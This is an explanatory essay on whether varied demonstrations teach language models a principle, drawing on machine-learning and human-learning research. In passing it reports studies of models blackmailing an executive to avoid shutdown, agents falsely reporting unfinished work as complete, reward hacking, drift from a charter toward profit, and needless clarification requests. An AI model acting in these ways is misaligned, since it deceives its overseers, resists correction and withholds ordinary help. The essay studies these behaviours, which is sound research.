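# Whether varied demonstrations teach a model the principle behind them

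## The question and the terms it needs

Developers of large language models teach a model how to behave partly by training it to imitate an assistant that acts well in example conversations. Each example is a demonstration, which shows the desired behaviour in one situation. The principle behind it is the general rule or value that makes the behaviour right, such as honesty when a lie would please. Developers can't demonstrate every situation, so they hope that a model trained on varied demonstrations will learn the principle and apply it in situations it hasn't seen. Psychologists have studied a similar question about human learners for decades, and in 2026 several AI companies published experiments that tested it in models.

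Suppose a developer trains a model on 1,000 chats. In each one, a user asks about a medical treatment, the evidence is thin, and the assistant admits that it does not know. The model then fails a coding task, and nobody would notice if it kept quiet. Will it admit the failure?

If it does, it may have learned something like "report the limits of what you know and of what you have done, even when a better-sounding answer would pass". If it does not, it has learned something narrower, perhaps to add caveats whenever the topic is medicine, or to express doubt about facts in the world but never about its own work. Each of these is a rival rule, which fits all the demonstrations as well as the intended principle does. The medical topic is a surface feature, because every demonstration has it but it is not what makes the admission right.

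An admission would not settle the matter either, because models already differ considerably in how often they admit to unfinished coding work. *Multi-step SWE* (Zeng, Liu and Lin, 2026) gave nine models long chains of programming tasks. Claude Opus 5.5 reported gaps in 68% of the steps it failed, while no model from outside Anthropic did so in more than 37%. The developer therefore needs to compare the model with the same model trained without the 1,000 chats, because only the difference between the two is evidence of what the chats taught.

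### How developers train and test a model

A language model first learns to predict text by training on a very large collection of web pages and other writing. Fine-tuning continues that training on a smaller, chosen set of examples. When the examples are demonstrations, fine-tuning adjusts the model's internal weights to make the demonstrated response in each chat more probable, word by word, given everything before it. In the medical case, this makes "the evidence does not settle this" more probable after a question about a supplement. The procedure does not represent the reason for a response unless the response states it, and any adjustment that makes the 1,000 responses more probable meets the training objective.

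Reinforcement learning trains a model on its own answers. The model responds to a prompt, a grader scores the response, and training strengthens the behaviour that scored well. The grader may be a person, a program or another model. A developer could reward the medical model for every answer that admits uncertainty where the evidence is weak. But a grader can score only what it can detect, so a report that confidently presents unfinished work as complete may score higher than an honest one.

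In document training, the developer generates texts that resemble ordinary web documents, such as blog posts, papers or short stories, rather than chats, and trains the model to predict them. For the worked case, these texts might describe an assistant that admits its mistakes and explain why it does so. Researchers also call this method synthetic document fine-tuning, or midtraining when it comes between the initial training and the fine-tuning. The content often comes from a model spec, also called a constitution, the developer's written statement of how its model should behave.

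Developers often combine these methods. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) describes a pipeline that starts with documents about a constitution's rules, then fine-tunes the model on questions to which one of the rules applies, and ends with 60 steps of reinforcement learning in which a judge scores answers against the constitution.

No combination of methods lets a developer train a model on every situation. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) treat this as obvious in *Teaching Claude Why*, an account of safety training at Anthropic, and a simple count supports them. At OpenAI, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, built a training set from fifteen traits, such as truthfulness, and twelve domains, such as law and education. That allows 180 pairings before anyone varies the format, the stakes or the user's persistence.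 People also start using models in new ways after the training data has been made. Kutasov and colleagues report that nearly all the safety training for the Claude 4 models consisted of chats without tools. This was enough while people mainly chatted with the models, but not once the models worked as agents, carrying out tasks by sending emails or running programs.

Developers therefore test models on situations that the training left out. A test is out-of-distribution when it differs from the training data in some stated respect, and that difference helps explain why a model fails the test. In a research update of June 2026, Google DeepMind's interpretability team fine-tuned Gemini 3 Flash on chats with a single question and a single answer, mostly advice on difficult situations, and listed how each of its tests differed from those chats. In one test, the model plays a therapist while a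 client's delusions escalate over many turns. Another gives the model tools and a strong incentive to break a constraint. A drop in score on the first would point to trouble with long conversations or hostile users, and a drop on the second to trouble with tools or performance pressure.

A honeypot evaluation is a staged test that gives a model an opportunity and a motive to misbehave. Anthropic and Google DeepMind report scores on one family of these, the agentic misalignment tests, which Lynch and colleagues introduced in 2025. The model works as an email agent at a fictional company. From the emails it learns that the company intends to replace it or shut it down, and that it could prevent this by doing something harmful. In the best-known version, it also learns that Kyle, who is handling the shutdown, is having an affair. The model can blackmail him, object through proper channels, or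 accept the decision. In other versions it can leak company data or put an employee in danger.

The usual score is the misalignment rate, the share of runs in which the model takes the harmful action. Teams average over different versions of the test, so their rates are not directly comparable. Kutasov and colleagues combine blackmail, sabotage of research and framing someone for a crime, whereas *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) describes leaks and danger to an employee.

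Li and colleagues explain why the test differs greatly from their own training chats. It involves long stretches of tool use, and the model discovers the opportunity itself, whereas a chat would state the dilemma openly. If the model refuses, it must also accept its own replacement. Kutasov and colleagues suspect that an insufficiently trained model treats the set-up as the opening of a dramatic story and behaves as AI characters in fiction do. If so, any high rate may reflect the stories in the model's training text more than a settled aim. Anthropic's own results show that a low rate can also mislead if the developer reached it by training on near copies of the test.

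### Six tests of having learned the principle

The coding question in the worked case changes the domain from medicine to software, the format from chat to tools, and what the model must admit from a gap in the evidence to a failure of its own. If the model hides the failure, the developer cannot tell which change led it to do so, so it helps to test the changes separately. A model has learned a principle to the extent that it passes the following six tests, which run roughly from easy to hard.

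The easiest test is a new case in a trained domain. The developer asks the medical model about a treatment that none of the 1,000 chats mentions and for which the evidence is again thin. If the model admits uncertainty, it has not merely memorised answers, but it could still be following any of the rival rules about medical caveats.

A test in a new domain changes the medical topic and keeps everything else the same. For example, a user in chat might paste in some code and ask whether it will run on an unusual machine, when the model cannot know. A model that has only learned to add caveats to medical answers would fail this test. Jagadeesh and colleagues ran a related test on a larger scale. They used reinforcement learning to reward good behaviour in health conversations only, and the model's score for not cheating on impossible coding tasks rose to 0.400, while a comparison model with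 the same amount of training scored 0.136.

The test is harder to pass when a surface feature conflicts with the principle. In the medical chats, the honest answer also sounded cautious, so a model could have learned the cautious tone alone. Suppose the model now sees a program crash and the user asks how it went. "Results may vary, and further testing is advisable" sounds cautious but hides what the model knows. The honest answer is to say bluntly that the program crashed. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) built an experiment on such conflicts. Their models assigned crews to trading runs. During fine-tuning, following a written charter and choosing the cheapest crew always led to the same choice, but in the test cases they led to different choices.

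A new format changes how the model acts. Instead of chatting, the model works in a code repository, runs tests that fail and writes a closing report. *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026) isolates this change by using the same prompts and policies about transferring funds, once with working tools and once without.

Scoring the closing report takes care because an agent can be wrong in good faith. In 52% of the failed steps that Zeng and colleagues studied, the agent reported the step as complete and named no shortcoming. Some of those agents had misread the specification and then written tests based on the same misreading, so they knew of no failure to admit. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, avoid this problem by comparing each report with the record of the agent's actions.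 They asked twelve models to review sets of files, and in 67.9% of runs the agent did not open every file. Only about a fifth of the reports on those runs admitted this. The rest either didn't mention it or claimed a complete review.

Results are better in other set-ups. *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026) covers fourteen configurations of coding agents. In 12 runs, most of them never took a shortcut while reporting the job as done. The two results are compatible because they involve different shortcuts, skipping part of a long review and faking a small repair. In the worked case, the developer therefore has to hold the task constant and make sure that the failure appears in the model's own log before an admission rate means anything.

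Sustained pressure and later training both test whether the behaviour lasts. Pressure acts within a conversation, whereas later training changes the model's weights. To apply pressure, the user might repeat over several turns that the client wants to hear only that the code is finished. Some failures cannot appear in a single exchange; Google DeepMind gives the example of a model that changes its mind when the user pushes back. In the case of later training, another team might train the medical model on coding tasks and reward it whenever the work looks complete, with no reward for candour.

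Existing evidence suggests that good behaviour can survive a fair amount of contrary instruction or later training. When Jagadeesh and colleagues put an instruction to give bad medical guidance in front of health questions, the average score of the model they had trained for good behaviour fell from 0.455 to about 0.336, while their comparison model's fell from 0.395 to 0.144. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that 84% of the gains from safety training remained after further training for helpfulness. That further training conflicted only mildly with safety, so the figure doesn't show what would happen if later training rewarded false reports.

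The last test is whether the model holds back where the principle does not apply. If a program runs and passes all its tests, for example, the model should say so without inventing a doubt. A model that confessed to failure on every occasion would pass the other five tests, but its confessions would be worthless to the user. Google DeepMind found that a model trained to ask for clarification of vague requests also asked for it when the question was "What is 1+1?". In the OpenAI experiment, refusals in everyday chats rose only from 1.5% to 2.7%, a change that a developer would hardly notice without counting.

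### Stating a principle and acting on it

An easier way to examine the medical model is to ask it whether an assistant should admit to a failed coding task. It may well answer yes and explain why, which would show that it can state the principle. All six tests concern whether the model acts on the principle, and a model can do one without the other.

Baines and colleagues produced the sharpest separation between what a model says about the charter and how it acts. They trained a model on documents about the charter, then fine-tuned it on 8,192 crew assignments in which charter and profit agreed. In test cases where the two conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. When they repeated the fine-tuning with 164 of the assignments changed to favour profit over the charter, that figure fell to 13%. In ordinary conversation, the two models still showed similar knowledge of the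 charter and claimed about equally often to put rules before profit. In another version, which used reinforcement learning, a model sometimes quoted the charter word for word in its written reasoning and then picked the cheaper crew. It is unclear whether it had forgotten some of the rules or was disregarding them.

A gap between stated values and advice also appears in models that nobody trained to have one. Rakshit, Zhang and Shen (2026), in *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models*, gave models personal dilemmas and asked which of ten basic values, such as security or benevolence, the advice should encourage. They then had the models write the advice and measured how well its values matched the stated ones. Perfect agreement scores 1, and random labels score about 0.3. The older model GPT-4o scored 0.45 when it answered directly and 0.42 when it first reasoned in four steps. Reasoning lowered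 agreement in three of the four models and raised it slightly in Gemini 3 Flash. The measure probably exaggerates the gap, because it treats advice as neutral towards any value left unmentioned, and short advice cannot cover all ten. This problem has less effect on the comparison between direct and reasoned answers, which does not support the idea that reasoning brings a model's advice into line with its stated values.

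Stated knowledge is still worth measuring. Google DeepMind's early models could list the traits described in their training documents before they reliably showed those traits in conversation, which suggests that a model can learn to describe a trait before it learns to act on it. Among Kutasov and colleagues' experimental models, those that recalled Anthropic's constitution better also behaved better on the blackmail test, although the researchers had worried that a model might memorise the constitution without internalising it. Those models had received only a little generic chat training after the documents, whereas the charter model that began to favour profit had been trained on demonstrations that conflicted with the charter. Recall may track conduct fairly well until later training changes the conduct, and interviewing the model would not reveal that change.

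## Why demonstrations leave the principle open, and what variety can rule out

The case for variety comes down to four premises:

1. Any set of demonstrations fits many rules.
2. Varied demonstrations contradict more of the wrong rules than uniform ones do.
3. A learner settles on whichever of the remaining rules is simplest for it.
4. That rule is the principle.

If all four premises are true, a developer who wants the medical model to admit when its code fails only has to vary the 1,000 chats enough. The first premise is a matter of logic. The second nearly is too, but its exceptions include some of the most likely wrong rules. The last two are claims about particular learners, and the evidence for them is much weaker.

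### How many rules fit

Suppose that situations differ in only ten respects, each with two values, such as medical or not, formal or informal, strong evidence or weak, which makes 2^10 = 1,024 possible situations. A rule, in the widest sense, is any way of sorting them into those where the assistant should volunteer a doubt and those where it should not. Demonstrations in eight different situations leave the other 1,016 open, so 2^1,016 rules still fit. Each further situation demonstrated halves that number, and only demonstrating all 1,024 would leave a single rule.

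Nearly all of these rules are patchworks that no learner would arrive at, but a few are plausible. In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) built models in which plausible rules compete. They first fine-tuned a model on transcripts from several "conditional policies", each of which assigns a behaviour to every type of task. Reinforcement learning on some of the tasks then selected the policies that earned the most reward on those tasks. The selected policies also determined how the model behaved on all the other tasks. In the medical case, "candid about medicine and about code" and "candid about medicine, silent about code" would earn the same reward from medical chats. Barzdukas and colleagues designed their models to fail in this way, so the experiment proves that such failures are possible but doesn't estimate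 how common they are.

### How fast variety removes surface features

A rule such as "volunteer a doubt only when the user writes formally" fits the demonstrations as long as every user in them writes formally, but one demonstration of volunteering a doubt to an informal user rules it out. So one way to measure the effect of variety is to count the surface features that are still constant after a given number of demonstrations.

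Assume that demonstrations have ten surface features, which vary independently, and that each feature has two equally likely values. The probability that a given feature has the same value in all n demonstrations is 2 × (1/2)^n, or 2^-(n-1), so the expected number of constant features is 10 × 2^-(n-1). That is 10 after one demonstration, 5 after two, 1.25 after four and about 0.08 after eight. If eight demonstrations are drawn at random, there is a 92% chance that all ten features vary among them.

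Adding features only slightly increases the number of demonstrations needed. The expected number of constants falls to 0.06 after 15 demonstrations with 1,000 features, and after 25 with a million. If real data behaved like this, 1,000 chats would be far more than necessary.

But real features seldom vary evenly. If each of the ten takes its common value in 95% of demonstrations, an average of about 6.6 are still constant after eight demonstrations. It takes about 95 demonstrations to bring that average down to 0.08, which even variation achieved with eight. Even then, only one odd example may contradict a rule based on a given feature, and a learner can get that example wrong with very little penalty.

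A feature that never varies is a worse problem, because adding more chats does not remove it. All 1,000 medical chats are about medicine, take place without tools and concern a gap in the evidence, never a mistake by the assistant. Each of these features is a confound, because it always appears alongside the principle and nothing in the data separates the two. Varying the diseases, the users or the length of the questions would not help. A developer can easily vary the topic after thinking of it, but it is harder to vary a feature that nobody has noticed. For instance, if one person or one model wrote all the chats, the admission might always come in the opening sentence.

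### "Always do this"

One rival rule, "always do this", survives no matter which surface features the developer varies. In the medical case it is "always volunteer a doubt". The developer chose situations in which the principle calls for the behaviour, so every demonstration shows it. The rival rule predicts the behaviour in every situation, so it fits all of these demonstrations, and adding more of the same kind cannot contradict it. In terms of the count above, whether the principle applies is itself a two-valued feature, and a set made only of positive examples holds it constant.

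Adding variety to such a set may even favour this rule, since it eliminates narrower rules such as "volunteer a doubt about medicine". A contrast case, an example in which the principle does not call for the behaviour and the right response is different, contradicts the broader rule. In the medical set, that could be a chat about a well-supported treatment in which the assistant says plainly that it works.

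A learner might find the limits of a behaviour from positive examples alone, by noticing where the behaviour never appears. Researchers have long asked whether children do this, since they learn largely without corrections that "I gave the library a book" is good English and "I donated the library a book" is not. Hsu and Griffiths (2009), in *Differential Use of Implicit Negative Evidence in Generative and Discriminative Language Learning*, compared generative and discriminative learners. A generative learner estimates the process that produces the sentences it hears. If it hears "donate" often but never in this construction, the absence is evidence that speakers avoid it. A discriminative learner only tries to separate good sentences from bad ones, regardless of how often each occurs, so it learns nothing from an absence. In a later abstract, *The impact of sampling assumptions on learning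 from indirect negative evidence*, Griffiths and Hsu describe two sets of assumptions about how examples are sampled, only one of which justifies drawing conclusions from what is missing.

Fine-tuning on chats is closer to the discriminative case, because it usually doesn't train the model to predict which messages users send. The absence of chats about well-supported treatments therefore doesn't directly train the model to behave differently when such a treatment comes up. Training on documents does teach the model to predict the whole text, so absences could in principle have more effect there.

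An unconditional rule may also be easier to learn. A commenter on the Alignment Forum post *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy* argues that a conditional policy requires the model to find a relation between input and output, whereas a change of personality applies whatever the input is. The commenter adds that the distinction is not sharp, because some personalities are conditional. Still, the argument fits the behavior of the Google DeepMind model that asked for clarification of "What is 1+1?".

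### Misleading features that combine

The count is also optimistic because a combination of features can stay constant while each feature varies. Suppose formal users always ask long questions and informal users always ask short ones. Formality and length both vary, but always together, so no chat shows what to do with a short formal question.

Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, used a simple mathematical model to work out how much variety it takes to eliminate combinations. The data come from E environments, which are groups of examples collected under different conditions; for the medical developer, they might be different specialties. Each example has a label, +1 or −1, and two sets of features. The invariant features relate to the label in the same way in every environment, as a principle should. The d environmental features also predict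 the label, but their relation to it changes between environments. The learner sees only a mixture of the two sets. It uses invariant risk minimisation, a training method that searches for a representation of the data on which the same classifier is the best possible in every environment.

If E is greater than d, the method finds a predictor that uses only the invariant features and therefore works in every new environment. If E is less than or equal to d, some predictor that relies on environmental features also meets the method's requirement and has lower expected error on the training data than the right one, so training leads to the wrong predictor.

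The threshold comes from counting equations. The learner can choose d weights to form a weighted sum of the environmental features. To pass as invariant, the sum must relate to the label in the same way in each environment, which gives one equation per environment. These equations have a solution with up to d environments but, barring coincidences, none with d + 1. Ten misleading features therefore require 11 environments, and 1,000 require 1,001, even though the feature-by-feature count gave only 15 demonstrations for 1,000 features.

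The theorem rests on strong assumptions. What the learner observes must be a linear function of the features, and the features must be normally distributed. The learner must know which environment each example came from and have unlimited examples from each. The environments must also avoid certain exact coincidences. A developer fine-tuning a language model cannot count on any of these conditions. Rosenfeld and colleagues show that without linearity, the method can fail badly on a new environment unless the training environments come close to covering the space of possible ones.

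The number of environments needed also depends on the training method. In a variant of the same model, Chen, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2021), in *Iterative Feature Matching*, give an algorithm for which this number grows only with the logarithm of the number of misleading features. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019), which introduced the original method, calls its own linear count pessimistic and reports that two environments were often enough in experiments. But Chen and colleagues also prove that in their model, ordinary training, which minimises the average error, needs a number of environments that grows at least linearly. Fine-tuning resembles ordinary training more than it resembles either special method. The figure of d + 1 shows that a learner free to combine features can keep using misleading ones long after each has varied, but it doesn't estimate how many domains a set of chats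 should cover.

### The coin at the end of the level

The best-known example of a surviving confound comes from the video game CoinRun, in which a character starts at the left of a level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward for reaching a coin. Koch, Langosco and colleagues trained agents on 100,000 generated levels (*Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2021; revised in 2022 with Langosco as lead author). The layouts varied a great deal, but the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers moved the coin at test time, the agent still avoided obstacles competently, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

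Success rates can hide this failure, because an agent that runs to the right will hit some coins by accident. In a later experiment, *CoinRun* (2023) reports that an agent with standard training collected the moved coin in 59.13% of levels. A baseline agent, included to estimate the rate of accidental collection, collected it in 55.50%. The paper suggests that the small difference may only reflect the trained agent's skill at staying alive.

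Koch and colleagues then trained more agents with the coin placed at random 2%, 3%, 6% or 11% of the time. The more often the coin moved in training, the less often the agent ran past it in the test, and even 2% made a large difference. One reader, commenting on the team's post (jbkjr and Langosco, 2021, *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures*), took the chart to mean that 2% had cut such failures to about a third. The same reader noticed that the agents died or got stuck more often as the coin moved more, so agents that avoided running past the coin did not always get it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a replication in which agents trained with coins spread over only the rightmost 20% of the level went on to collect coins anywhere in it.

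These results support the premise that variety contradicts wrong rules, as long as the right feature varies. However, they can make the task look easier than it is. Two per cent of 100,000 levels is 2,000 levels, and some other games needed a larger share. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) trained agents as mice in three kinds of maze. In one, the cheese was usually in the top-left corner, so "go to the corner" and "go to the cheese" mostly led to the same moves. With standard training, the mouse kept heading for the corner until the cheese was elsewhere in about 10% of the training levels. A maze with keys and chests also needed about 10%, and one with cheese on a dish needed about 1%.

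Abdel Sadek and colleagues also prove a theorem that explains why rare counterexamples can fail to rule out a wrong rule. If rewards range from 0 to 1 and the wrong rule gives the wrong answer in a share α of the training levels, following it loses at most α on average. Training never reaches the exact optimum. If it stops within ε of the optimum, and α is no larger than ε, an agent that follows the wrong rule everywhere is already good enough for training to stop. For example, with counterexamples in 1% of levels and a tolerance of 2%, training can stop while the agent still follows the wrong rule. In the elimination count, a single counterexample eliminates a rule, but when a learner only approximately fits its data, counterexamples must be frequent enough or reduce reward enough to affect what it learns.

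Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested a remedy that finds the levels where the agent falls furthest short of what it could have earned and trains on those more often. In the corner maze, all their versions of this method worked with counterexamples in 1% of levels, whereas standard training had needed 10%. The method has nothing to select if no level with the cheese elsewhere turns up, unless it can also edit levels to create one. It also needs a reliable reward in the unusual levels, and a developer's grader may be least reliable in such cases.

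Language models can also respond to a small share of their training data. Baines and colleagues' model shifted from following its charter to pursuing profit after fine-tuning on a dataset in which 164 crew assignments, 2% of the examples, caused the change.

### When the examples allow two answers

A CoinRun agent learns the game from scratch, whereas a language model already has leanings from its earlier training. *Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025) measured these leanings in nine models. Each model saw a series of choices that one user had made between two AI assistants. In one series, the user always picks the assistant that avoids harm and gives frequent updates over the one that corrects past errors and gives few updates. The user might care about avoiding harm or might just like frequent updates, since both explanations fit every choice. To separate them, a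 test question asks the model to predict whether the user would pick an assistant that avoids harm but gives few updates or one that corrects past errors and gives frequent updates. The score is the share of questions on which the model predicts the choice that matches the value, which in this example is avoiding harm.

The researchers used eleven values, six from W. D. Ross's list of moral duties and five from Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic human values. For surface features, they used twenty contrasts that crowdworkers had rated as shallow, such as formal or informal address. They combined the values and surface features into 400 patterns across eight fields, including law, finance and health care. For each pattern, they put 5, 20 or 40 examples into the prompt and asked ten questions, for a total of 12,000 questions per model. The models' weights did not change, so they learned only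 from the prompt.

On average, the models followed the value in 30% of their answers, where 50% would mean no preference. All nine scored below 50%, from 23% for GPT-4.1 mini to 40% for Gemini 2.0 Flash. Larger models did slightly worse overall, and the smaller model scored higher in three of five pairs from the same family. The models followed tradition in 51% of their answers, but most other values much less often.

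The number of examples made almost no difference, as the elimination count predicts, with scores of 0.31 for 5 examples and 0.30 for both 20 and 40. The tasks and wording varied within a series, but the surface feature and the value always appeared together, so the fortieth example did no more to separate them than the first.

An obvious objection is that the examples do not determine a right answer. A user who has chosen frequent updates forty times may well want frequent updates. If so, the test measures a model's prior leaning rather than its ability to learn a value, and a score of 0.30 is not an error rate.

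The objection is largely correct, and Ashkinaze and colleagues concede much of it. They accept that the value-based prediction is not always the reasonable one, and they suggest reading the results as a measure of inductive biases, meaning which rules a learner tends to favor when several fit the data. Their studies with people do not establish a right answer either, because the researchers told participants which value the user held, or which combination to look for, before asking about the options.

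In a follow-up on 1,302 of the questions, the researchers told the models to go by the user's underlying values, not shallow preferences, wherever the two conflicted. This removed most of the doubt about what the question asked for, yet the average rose only from 0.30 to 0.33. When the models had to give a short rationale before answering, the average fell to 0.25, and the rationales often mentioned the surface features. The models could recognise the values well enough to pick the matching option 95% of the time when told which value a user held. But they seldom worked out from the choices alone that the value was what mattered. All nine models date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may score differently.

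The benchmark shows which rule models choose when the examples fit two rules equally well, which bears on two premises of the argument from variety. The premise that a learner settles on the simplest remaining rule is fairly well supported, since the models had a consistent preference between the two rules, and any two models gave the same answer 74% of the time on average. But Ashkinaze and colleagues did not measure simplicity separately, so the preference may have another source, such as how openly the text mentions each feature. The results count against the premise that the simplest rule is the principle, since the models mostly preferred the surface feature. They are not evidence against variety itself, because the benchmark deliberately leaves out the variety that would separate the two rules.

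### Simplest for which learner?

Models do not always favour surface features. In *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations*, Si, Friedman and colleagues (2023) used a similar design with two older versions of GPT-3. They gave each model 16 labelled texts in which two features predicted the label equally well, then tested it on texts where the features disagreed. With reviews, both versions generally relied on whether the review was positive or negative, rather than on its length or final punctuation mark. Sentiment is arguably the deeper feature, but language models also pick it up very readily.

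On tasks that involved comparing two texts, the original GPT-3 tended to rely on shallow features, such as whether the same words appeared in both texts. The version with additional training to follow instructions relied on the meaning. Both were given the same demonstrations, so the difference came from their earlier training. Which principle counts as simplest therefore depends on the model's earlier training, and a developer cannot determine it from the demonstrations alone.

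Strong leanings were also hard to reverse. Averaged over tasks, the instruction-trained version used the alternative feature in 30.5% of test cases. Replacing some of the ambiguous examples with ones that fitted only that feature raised the figure by 21 percentage points, to about half. Explanations that named the feature raised it by 34 points. But when Si and colleagues tried to make this version classify reviews by punctuation, it still classified them by sentiment.

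If "simplest" just means whatever the learner chooses, the third premise is true by definition and can't be used to predict anything. It needs a measure of simplicity that does not depend on the outcome. Koch and colleagues say a wrong goal should be easier to learn if it is simpler to describe, gives more frequent feedback, or is easier to predict than the true goal. They suggest that the agent in CoinRun learned to move right because that is a simple sequence of actions. In another of their experiments, neither goal had that advantage. An agent that had learned to fetch a yellow gem had to choose between a yellow star and a red gem, and it almost always chose the star. Nobody could have predicted this preference for colour over shape from the training levels, because every goal in them was both yellow and a gem.

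*Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* comes closer to an independent measure. It studies models that, after fine-tuning on narrowly harmful examples, also give malicious answers to unrelated questions. Experts surveyed before the results were known had failed to predict this effect. Models can learn the narrow behaviour by itself, but the paper finds that the general solution is measurably more stable and more efficient. A model trained on good demonstrations may therefore extend candour well beyond medicine because the broad rule is easier to learn, but for the same reason it may express doubt where none is called for.

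A learner also may not settle on one rule at all. The CoinRun agent has one component that chooses actions and another that estimates how much reward lies ahead. Koch and colleagues found that the second component gave high estimates near the wall at the end of the level, whether or not a coin was there. They then made the wall passable. An agent with the single goal of reaching the wall should have stopped there or come back, but this one kept going in all 114 cases in which it reached the wall. From the same training, the component that estimates reward had learned something like "reach the wall" and the component that chooses actions something like "move right", instead of "get the coin".

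A learner's ability to represent the right rule also does little to support the fourth premise. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain*, compare two ways for a model to work through a problem that breaks into subtasks. In standard chain-of-thought reasoning, the model can read everything it has written so far. A recursive model solves each subtask in a separate context that contains only that subtask. This restriction brings little benefit on problems like those in training, but on problems from a new domain the standard model can fail because it has learned to rely on text outside the current subtask, which happened to help in training. The standard model could have represented the recursive rule, but the shortcut was simpler.

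The recursive model avoids this shortcut without extra variety because it is never given the text the shortcut depends on. A developer can sometimes remove a confound in the same way, for example by deleting a label that appears only in the safety chats. If the confound is the topic of the conversation or the fact that the model is chatting, the developer cannot remove it and has to vary it, add contrast cases, or change which rule comes most easily to the model before showing it the demonstrations. Li and colleagues did the last of these in an experiment on preferences about cheese.

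## How variety in examples affects human learning

People also have to generalise from limited examples, and psychologists have varied those examples in experiments since at least the 1960s. *How variability shapes learning and generalization* (Raviv, Lupyan and Green, 2022) reviews this research across fields from motor skills to language, and concludes that more varied examples usually make learning harder at first but eventually lead to more general and robust performance. However, many experiments have found no benefit, and some have found harm. These exceptions help to show which kinds of variety are worth adding to a training set.

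### Four kinds of variety

Raviv and colleagues point out that researchers use "variability" for at least four things: the number of examples, how much they differ, the range of contexts they appear in, and the order in which the learner sees them.

The number of different examples can change while the amount of practice stays the same. Gorman's dissertation on varied practice describes an experiment by Nosofsky and colleagues (2019) in which people learned ten categories of rock. One group saw three rocks from each category many times, and another saw nine from each category fewer times. The second group classified new rocks better. A developer faces the same choice when deciding whether to write 1,000 different medical chats or write 250 and train on each four times.

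Examples can be made more varied without adding more of them. Perry and colleagues (2010) taught infants the names of new kinds of object over nine weeks, using three objects of each kind. One group played with the three objects that adults had rated most similar, and the other with the three rated least similar. All the infants learned the names, but those who had played with the less similar objects were better at applying them to new ones. In the medical case, the developer could write 1,000 chats about vitamins or spread them across vitamins, surgery and psychotherapy.

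Context is what surrounds an example. For instance, a reader may meet a new word in one story or in several. Similarly, a developer could keep a medical question and its honest answer fixed while changing who asks, what instructions the assistant has received, or whether the exchange takes place by chat or email.

The same examples can have different effects when shown in a different order. Sakamoto and colleagues (2008) taught people two categories of lines that differed only in length. The lengths varied equally within each category, but one category's lines appeared in order of length and the other's in random order. People were more likely to assign a line whose length fell between the two categories to the one they had seen in random order, perhaps because the larger jumps from one line to the next made it seem more varied. A developer's corresponding choice is whether to finish one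 domain before starting the next or to shuffle them together.

*Variability of Practice, Information Processing, and Decision Making*, a commentary on research into motor skills, argues that when two groups practise the same variations in different orders, only the schedule can explain a difference in what they learn. An experiment that compares shuffled variations with a single repeated task changes both the variety and the schedule, so it cannot show which one helped.

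Raviv notes in the Max Planck Institute for Psycholinguistics' *The role of variability* (2022) that nobody had directly compared the four kinds of variety when the review appeared. A developer with a fixed budget therefore can't choose between paying for more chats, more domains or more formats based only on the general finding that variety helps.

### Finding the constant part of a changing string

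Gómez's *Variability and Detection of Invariant Structure* (2002) shows how variation in an irrelevant feature can help learners. Adults and 18-month-olds listened to three-word strings from an artificial language, such as "pel kicey jic". The first word determined the last, while the middle word came from a separate pool. Each learner heard one of two languages, which had the same pairs of neighbouring words and differed only in which first word went with which last word. A learner could therefore tell the languages apart only by learning the link between the first and last words.

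The pool of middle words ranged from 2 to 24 words. Adults and infants learned the link between the first and last words only when the pool was largest, which made neighbouring words least predictive of each other.

Suppose a language has three first words, each with its own last word. With two middle words, it has six strings, and each first word is followed by a given middle word half the time. With 24 middle words, it has 72 strings, and that proportion falls to one in 24. In both languages, the first word always predicts the last. A learner of the smaller language can memorise whole strings or concentrate on neighbouring pairs, which recur often. In the larger language, each pair is rare and there are too many strings to memorise easily, so the link between the first and last words stands out as the only constant.

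Ruling out wrong rules does not fully explain this result. Even two middle words are enough to show that the middle word doesn't determine the last one, because each appears with all three endings. The learners with small pools had this evidence but did not use it. Apparently, they noticed nothing else until there was enough variation to make the neighbouring pairs unhelpful. *An attention based associative account of adjacent and nonadjacent dependency learning* explains such findings by what learners pay attention to, and notes that people learn links across a gap under far more restrictive conditions than links between neighbours.

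If models learn as people do, the medical developer may need examples covering many treatments. A learner could memorise an answer for each of two treatments, but with hundreds it would do better to notice how strong the evidence is. However, Gómez's learners also heard several first words, so they could discover that a different beginning led to a different ending. The medical chats offer no such contrast because they are all about thin evidence.

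### Slower learning at the start

*High variability orthographic training* (Pelzl, 2025) measured both a drawback and a benefit of variety. In one experiment, 190 students who knew no Chinese learned 24 Chinese characters. One group saw every character in a single typeface, and the other saw each character in three. In a later test, the students had to pick out the learned characters from similar-looking ones. Those trained on one typeface responded faster when the test used that typeface but much more slowly when it used a new one. The students who saw three typefaces coped better with the change.

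In an experiment by Catalano and Kleiner (1984), participants watched a row of bulbs light up one after another and pressed a button when they expected the last one to light. Some practised with lights moving at a single speed, and others at speeds of 5, 7, 9 and 11 miles per hour. The varied group did worse during practice. When tested at new speeds of 1, 3, 13 and 15 miles per hour, both groups became less accurate the further the speed was from those they had practised, but the varied group's accuracy fell less steeply.

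Varied contexts can similarly hinder learning. In *Diversity of narrative context disrupts the early stage of learning the meanings*, Hulme, Begum and colleagues (2023) found that when adults learned new words in their own language, meeting the words in diverse stories disrupted the early stage of learning.

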